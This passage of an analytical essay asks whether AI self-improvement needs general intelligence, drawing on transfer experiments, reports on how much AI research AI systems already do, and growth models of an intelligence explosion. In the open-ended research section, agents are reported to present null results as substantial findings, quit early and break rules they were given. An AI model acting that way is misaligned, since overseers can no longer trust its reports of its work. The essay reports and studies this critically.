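After the talk, someone asked whether a single system with both abilities would be more useful. Drexler expected general learning algorithms to arrive but doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything. He asked what the reward would be for a system that had to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot. Language models have since provided a partial answer, because predicting text is a single task that covers chemistry and Greek, though it covers little of robot control.

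A collection also needs a coordinator to choose the services for each job, put them in order and notice when none of them fits. If only a general intelligence can do this, the collection needs one after all. Drexler replies in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, that coordination is just another task, and that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". Software already links the routine steps of machine learning, from checking the data to choosing a model, adjusting its settings and monitoring how it performs. But he also says language models now supply "a more integrated kind of generality", because they can understand a request, use other tools and judge the results.

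Drexler's reply works for routine jobs, where the steps are known in advance, but it is less convincing for the service that develops new services. To make the collection comprehensive, that service must turn a description of a task nobody has automated into a program that can do it. In Chollet's terms, it would be the intelligent system and its products would be skill programs. Drexler shows that a general system needn't do all the work itself, but the process that adds new services still has to be general.

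People can play this part as long as they stay involved, though Drexler expects the process to need fewer and fewer human insights. A city is also a collection of specialists that can do far more than any of its members, but its specialists are people, most of whom could learn a different trade.

### Experiments on transfer

Programs can check answers in mathematics and code, so these are the easiest subjects for a language model to practise without human help. If that practice also improves its performance in other subjects, self-improvement in a few areas could make the model more capable in general. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026 by training models on one subject and evaluating them on others.

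In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The logic problems were about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles included 36 other kinds of problem. The table gives the change in each test score in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
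|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the subjects made the model much better at mathematics, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems. But the model got much better at puzzles only when it trained on puzzles, and became good at logic only when it trained on logic.

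Some of the gains in science scores probably came from the model giving usable answers more often, rather than from getting better at science. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. The model scored about 10% before mathematics training, presumably because many of its replies contained no usable answer, and 19.6% afterwards, which is still worse than guessing.

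Learning a second subject could also damage the first. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% in science, but only 25.4% after further training in mathematics. Training in mathematics before science instead raised the science score to 40.8%. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8% in logic, compared with 95.4% when it trained on all three together. A system that improved one skill at a time would therefore have to keep checking or practising the old ones.

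The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics. They trained one version with reinforcement learning on its own attempts and another to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Before training | Learned from its own attempts | Learned by imitation |
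|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Huan and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one that learned mathematics by imitation and one that learned it from its own attempts. Both improved greatly, but the one that learned by imitation got worse at programming and at following instructions. Imitation also changed the model's output far more, even on unrelated tasks. The researchers saw a similar difference when they tested more than 20 published models. This is encouraging for self-improvement, since a system that learns from its own attempts seems less likely to lose its other abilities.

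A model trained on a narrow task can still lose abilities in other areas. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base version and one already trained to follow instructions. Practice on Countdown puzzles raised the base version's score on those puzzles from 1% to 77%, but its average programming score fell from 67% to 30%. The instruction-trained version lost only about two points in programming. Practice in programming lowered the base version's mathematics score from 56% to 51% but raised the instruction-trained version's from 69% to 72%. The researchers traced some of the losses to badly formatted answers, so the base version's scores may understate its ability.

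*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated statistical guarantees of how well models would perform outside their training subject. The guaranteed performance was better than the original model's in nine of twelve pairings of training and test subjects. Training on mathematics helped models with every other subject, but training on writing database queries made them worse at mathematics.

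*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on ordinary chat prompts and used another model to score the replies. The models improved at mathematics nearly as much as they did when trained on it. Chat can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training probably brought out ability the models already had. Performance on open-ended tasks such as chat was harder to improve. Those gains required a model as judge, and they grew as the training prompts became more open-ended.

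Yang and colleagues suspect something similar in their own results. Their model's original training probably included a lot of mathematics and far less logic and puzzles, which would explain why practice in other subjects improved its mathematics much more than its logic or puzzle-solving. If so, most of this transfer resembles Hanson's drugged patient, whose abilities return when the drug wears off. The experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may show more transfer. But all of these models had already been trained on text about a huge range of subjects, so the experiments don't show what practice in one subject would do for a system trained on nothing else.

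### What would count as a case

To show that a narrow system had become general, researchers would first have to show that it was narrow to begin with. It would have to fail at other kinds of task even after help with the format and a little practice, since otherwise later training might only reveal abilities it already had. Researchers would also need to compare it with a copy that received the same data, computing power and human help but could not change itself. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether the extra breadth came from self-improvement or from the people or the data.

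The final test would have to cover many kinds of tasks that researchers chose after training, including some the system had to learn from scratch. As *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues, excellent performance on one type of task is no reason to assume broad ability. The paper adds that a few failures at easy tasks don't disprove broad ability, so the system would not have to succeed at every task.

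No AI system so far has met these conditions. AlphaZero stayed narrow, EURISKO depended on Lenat for each new field, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents began with language models that were already broad. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about AlphaZero, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms, including some used to train its own language model. He accepts that these systems improve parts of their own machinery, but says they come nowhere near self-sustaining growth of general intelligence.

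Klainerman also doubts that such growth could come from optimising a goal people have set, because nobody could write down a goal that would lead to the discovery of algebra or general relativity. Evolution is a counterexample, since natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction and still produced people who discovered both, though this does not show that a computer could do the same in a reasonable time.

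Language models are the closest thing to a narrow system that became general. Developers trained them on one task, predicting text, and they learned to do thousands of others. But this wasn't self-improvement, because people designed the training and their breadth came from human writing on almost every subject.

A narrow task can require broad knowledge. Drexler gives the example of a translation program, which would translate a chemistry book better if it understood chemistry. A Go program never needs chemistry, however strong it becomes. Programming is more like translation, because people want software for every kind of work. A system that kept improving at programming would eventually need to understand how a laboratory or a tax office works to write software for it, but the system could become more general only if it had some way to learn about such places.

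## How much AI research AI systems now do, and where they fall short

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, which then take on more of the work. The models, tools and employees together form a self-improving system, so self-improvement doesn't require one program to do everything. This system resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that people still do most of the coordinating.

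AI research consists roughly of choosing which problems to work on, choosing which experiments to run, writing code, and running the experiments. For example, a team might decide that its next model should make fewer mistakes in long calculations. The team then picks a few changes to test, such as new training data or a different reward, writes the code for them, starts the training runs, and fixes whatever crashes. AI systems now write most of the code at some companies and run many of the experiments. They have recently become good at choosing experiments when there is a clear score to raise, but they are still poor at choosing which problems to work on.

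### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was an early case of a language model improving the process that trains it. Its design, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), is much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that the agent edits other programs and not itself. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve shows language models some earlier versions with their scores, tests the changes they propose, and keeps the promising ones for later rounds.

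Two of Google's Gemini models act as the proposer. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies fewer but deeper ones.

Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for sharing out jobs among the machines in its data centres, some of which run out of memory while their processors still have spare capacity, or the other way round. Google Cloud reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found some unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. The chip designers checked that the circuit still worked without them and put the change into an upcoming chip, according to VentureBeat.

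The third saving was in training Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small piece of code that training runs over and over, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The second number is so much smaller because of Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a whole process when only one part gets faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/k}$$

where

- $f$ is the share of the original time that the part took;
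- $k$ is how many times faster the part has become;
- $S$ is how many times faster the whole process has become.

With $k = 1.23$ and an overall saving of 1%, $f$ is about 5%, so even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve helped to improve Gemini, the model that proposes its changes, but only slightly. It made Gemini faster to train without making it better at suggesting changes, much as a compiler that compiles itself can become faster without producing better code. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. People also chose which programs to improve and how to score them.

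### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic says this eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because extra code isn't always useful. In March 2026 it also surveyed 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects this figure is also too high. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed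 its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even an accurate figure for coding would be a poor measure of research as a whole. By Amdahl's law, if writing code used to take 40% of a project's time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about one and a half times as fast.

Claude can now also work from quite vague requests. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. It confirmed a fix in about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days. When the coding work was at its most open-ended, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, compared with 26% half a year earlier. Another copy of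 Claude judged success, mainly by whether the engineer had needed to correct the work, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

Anthropic's engineers now have trouble reviewing all this code, so the company has added an automated Claude reviewer that checks every change. In a test on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on Anthropic's website. Claude therefore does some of the evaluating as well as the proposing. But engineers wrote the code used in that test, and Claude might still miss mistakes in code it wrote itself.

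### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small neural network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

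Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up doesn't show what Claude could achieve in real training, because the result depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. Engineers had presumably already worked hard on Gemini's kernel, which AlphaEvolve sped up by 23%. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another and with a person, and both comparisons changed greatly within a year.

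OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, in ordinary research work, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. In more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once.

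OpenAI estimated in a November follow-up that, of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These success rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over to agents. Researchers presumably don't hand over tasks they expect an agent to fail, which makes the rate higher than it would be for research in general. They also hand over harder work as the models improve, so the rise since March may understate how much the agents have improved.

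### Choosing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents designed all the experiments. The agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest sensible result is the weak model's own score, and the highest is the score the strong model would reach if it trained on correct answers. Researchers measure how much of this gap a method recovers. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

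Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and recovered 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two people working normal hours would work about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had perhaps ten times as long, but few companies would find $18,000 expensive for the result.

The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so some of what the agents found may have worked only on the models or data they experimented with, a familiar risk when a system works towards a single score. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

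*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with experts more carefully, using eight research tasks. It is designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it codes. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI, and at most 120 hours in total.

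Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked with the same coding agent and limits but could not use AI to design experiments. The best expert attempt at each task became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did. That multiplier is a rough estimate because there were only eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

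Relative to the experts' scores, the models' final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, without speeding up as the multiplier did. The two trends can differ because the multiplier depends on how soon a model matches the expert, with no extra credit for going further. Recent models have mostly become faster at reaching an expert's result, which is valuable when computing power is scarce, and have improved less at finding far better results.

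Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated the model's step better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

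Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so winning 64% of them doesn't show that the model is a better researcher. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won about 20% of these, it would match the researchers overall only if roughly two thirds of their decisions were bad. Nobody carried out the steps the models suggested, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence of progress, because every model faced the same moments.

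### Open-ended research

Most of these tests gave the models a clear score to raise, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did not. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got one of the questions, six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's version as they would any other submission.

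| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall grades were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, found nothing, and presented this as a substantial finding.

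Both agents also dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They stopped with time left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though the papers didn't meet their own standard. They had sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both final papers broke conference rules that the instructions had covered.

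Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, though. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. NeurIPS reviewing is also unreliable. A 2021 repeat of the process suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. But this mostly affects papers near the borderline, and these were well below it.

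### Choosing problems

Researchers have less evidence about whether models can choose good problems, partly because it can take years to find out which problems were worth working on. The available tests compare models' choices with people's opinions rather than with how the research turned out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. They estimate that an experienced researcher agrees with the answer key 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

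In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with research published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions that researchers took but fell far behind on concrete approaches. By this measure, a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure.

In practice, companies hardly use models for high-level research planning. OpenAI sorted the text that its agents produce into the phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text. This share understates the importance of planning, because a plan takes fewer words than a program. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas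 to pursue.

### The speed of the whole process

METR has made the most thorough attempt to measure the combined effect of AI systems' research work. Between August and October 2026, it spent eleven weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

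METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Estimate | Rate of progress since October 2025, relative to before |
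|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It isn't sure why the estimate falls when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people who see only the public models will see less acceleration.

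METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

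Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing material. METR adds that much of that material could be interpreted in several ways. The report is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but readers have to take the most important part on trust.

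If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better software. Let $g_c$ be the rate of growth from computing power and $g_s$ the rate from software. If the total doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, the new rate for software has to be

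$$g_s' = 2(g_s + g_c) - g_c = 2g_s + g_c$$

If computing power and software used to contribute equally, software must now improve three times as fast. If computing power contributed half as much as software, software must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.

Better software needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each, then making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra thinks the increase needed today may be nearer ten times, because researchers have used up the easiest improvements. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

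That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because staff estimates are unreliable and the calculation depends heavily on its starting assumptions. If progress is 1.3 times as fast rather than twice as fast, and computing power and software used to contribute equally, the same calculation gives about 2.6 times as much labour. Both figures are compatible with METR's evidence.

### Why the results differ

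A doubling of progress at Anthropic is compatible with the two rejected papers because the agents worked under different conditions. METR measured a company in which people choose the problems and agents do much of the rest, whereas Kirgis and colleagues left the agents on their own. An agent that does all the engineering but stops at a weak result is still very useful to a researcher who can tell it to keep going.

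Agents also do best when a program can score their work. An agent can use the score to see whether an experiment helped, and keep working if it didn't. The agents in the supervision project and in TasteVal had such a score throughout. An agent writing a paper has to judge for itself whether its evidence answers the question, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at this. METR's estimate is also biased towards checkable work, because the benchmarks in the index mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, so models may be improving more slowly at other tasks.

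The tests also set different standards. TasteVal compares a model with the best of a few experts who each had 40 hours of computing. The two NeurIPS papers took months of work, while the agents had six days.

Some of the disagreement may already be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both older than Opus 5.5, the model that did best on TasteVal. If models really double their efficiency at choosing experiments every three months, a test from July could be misleading by December. Nobody has yet tested whether the same improvement carries over to judging finished research.

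Anthropic argues that the missing judgement matters less than one might think, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This is plausible, and it would explain how progress could speed up so much while people still choose the directions. But the argument is about people who direct many agents. A system without those people would have to notice when fixing and enlarging had stopped working, and the agents that ignored dozens of bad reviews give little reason to think that it would.

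### Broad models with uneven skills

None of these systems is as capable as a person at everything. An agent that plans experiments better than experts may fail to use the time it has, and OpenAI's agents are three times as likely to succeed at one kind of research work as at another. Yet these systems have helped build better successors. A system therefore doesn't need human-level ability at everything to take part in its own improvement, and if "general intelligence" means such ability, the claim that self-improvement requires it is false.

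Self-improvement on this scale may still require broad competence, a weaker requirement than general intelligence. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, all of these systems rely on broadly trained language models, so they don't show that a narrow system could do the same work. This is true even of AlphaEvolve, although speeding up a kernel is one of the narrowest tasks in AI research.

Narrow programs can do parts of AI research. By 2019, a search program that could do nothing else had designed the best image-recognition networks. But people had decided what it could vary and how to score the results, so it took over only one step of the process. Language models have taken over many steps at once. Tracing a crash through a company's computers, for example, involves reading logs, understanding what an engineer wants and knowing how several kinds of software behave.

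The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study struggled to use six days well, abandon plans that weren't working, and remember instructions until the end, though they had no trouble with machine learning as a subject. These skills matter in any long project, so a system that could do AI research entirely without people might need abilities that would also make it better at a great deal of other work. That is a reason to take the weaker form of the necessity claim seriously, but not a strong one, because training agents to manage long research projects might not make them any better at managing other long projects, just as practice in mathematics hardly helped a model with puzzles.

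## What share of AI research must be automated for progress to sustain itself

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 90 days' worth of it instantly. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project can't go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is at its own part. If AI takes over 99 days' worth, the limit is a hundred times. This is Amdahl's law for the case where the improved part takes no time at all:

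$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 - f}$$

where $f$ is the share of the work that AI takes over and $S_{\max}$ is the greatest possible speed-up. The calculation assumes that people do the remaining tasks in sequence and at their old pace.

Researchers can therefore try to measure how much of AI research a system can do, instead of asking how general it must be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Automating 26% of the work can by itself make research at most 1.35 times as fast, though AI also helps people with much of the other 74%. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, summarised in METR's *Notes*, forecasts 99% automation in about 2032.

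Progress sustains itself only if it keeps accelerating without extra chips or researchers, even as the easiest improvements run out. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, but that alone wouldn't meet this condition. Automating a fixed share of the work can't meet it either, because the work left to people eventually limits the overall pace, so the share that only people can do has to keep falling.

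### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to answer several questions, including how fast it has to fall. Older growth models measure all research effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli's example is that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

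To avoid this, he divides AI progress in two. Capability, in his sense, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency if AI could already do it. The model is

$$1 - \alpha = A^{-\mu}, \qquad \nu = c\,A^{\eta}, \qquad \dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where

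- $A$ is the level of AI technology, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it is rising;
- $\alpha$ is capability, so $1 - \alpha$ is the share of tasks that only people can do;
- $\mu$ sets how quickly that share shrinks as technology improves;
- $\nu$ is efficiency, and $\eta$ sets how quickly it rises;
- $R$ is the combined research output of people and AI;
- $\lambda$ is how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work;
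- $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find;
- $c$ and $\delta$ are constants.

The number of researchers, $L$, and the stock of chips stay fixed. One more quantity, $\sigma$, measures how well extra output on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. At 0 it doesn't help at all, and the scarcest task sets the pace. If AI's part of the work became free and unlimited, research output would rise to a ceiling of

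$$\bar{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

With $\sigma = 0$, this gives the same limits as the simple calculation, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limits are about 370 times and 134,000 times. So how much the last few tasks matter depends heavily on $\sigma$, which he takes from an existing model of AI automation and varies from 0 to 0.83.

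Progress sustains itself in the model only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

The condition on the left is for efficiency, which must more than double each time the total research ever done doubles, or the next doubling will take too long. The condition on the right is for capability, and requires the ceiling to more than double over the same period. The share of tasks that only people can do must then fall by more than half if $\sigma = 0$, and by about a quarter if $\sigma = 0.61$.

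### Why neither can replace the other

If AI gets more efficient but never learns new tasks, output levels off as it approaches the ceiling. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't get faster take up a growing share of the total cost.

Learning new tasks isn't enough for AI to sustain progress. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 900 more. Even if AI learns to do every task, the company has the output of at most 1,000 researchers, because the same chips must cover more tasks. Ideas keep getting harder to find while the workforce stays the same size, so progress slows. In the wider economy, automation can pay for more machines, but Tadepalli assumes that new chips would arrive too slowly to matter, so the company can add AI researchers only by running them more efficiently.

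### The estimates

Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency is the falling cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, this cost fell about 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). Combining this with three estimates based on training costs, he estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency grew slightly faster than the research effort that produced it.

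Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed.

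He expresses both results as returns, which must exceed 1 for the conditions to hold:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges Tadepalli considers plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

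He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate range from about 9% to more than threefold a year.

The capability estimate may be too high. Anthropic's figures imply that the share of work AI didn't complete by itself fell by about 25% in about five months, from 99% to 74%. Tadepalli's estimates imply a fall of around 65% over a similar period. If Anthropic's slower rate were typical, his formula would give a capability return of about 1, which would make the case for capability as doubtful as the case for efficiency. This is only a rough check, because it covers five months at one company, and AI may be able to do more than the company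 lets it do alone.

### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs automated researchers but leaves out what they need for experiments. A million automated researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power, but their two methods gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues think much depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. However, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.

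The model also uses length as the only measure of a task's difficulty, so AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But on tasks of similar length, OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. If judging finished research is hard for some reason other than its length, a longer time horizon won't automate it.

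Finally, the model assumes that the rates of improvement stay constant relative to the level of technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts" instead, because AI will help with some parts of building an AI system more than others. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. Progress may be fast on the easy parts and then stall on the rest.

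They also estimate how strong the feedback is today. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising. Tadepalli asks a different question, whether recent trends would eventually be enough if they continued, so the two findings don't conflict. In a research note of the same name, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) add that none of the evidence for a lasting bottleneck is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

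### More researchers or better ones

Many models of an intelligence explosion contain no measure of intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that they often start with an AI that can already do research as well as a person, and let $A$ stand for how cheaply it runs. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power $C$ multiplied by $A$. Putting $CA$ in place of $R$ in the growth equation gives

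$$\dot{A} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

which is explosive if $\lambda > \beta$. This is Tadepalli's efficiency condition with $\eta = 1$. There is no condition for capability because the model assumes that AI can do every task from the start.

Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", in which the number of researchers soars but they don't have to become any cleverer. He considers such models a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on their own intelligence. But unlimited efficiency would not guarantee success at every intellectual task, especially where no program can score the answers. So such an explosion wouldn't show that self-improvement had produced general intelligence, and the models also assume much of the necessary breadth from the start.

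### The length of a cycle

These equations also treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain took effect at once. But a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this period the generation time.

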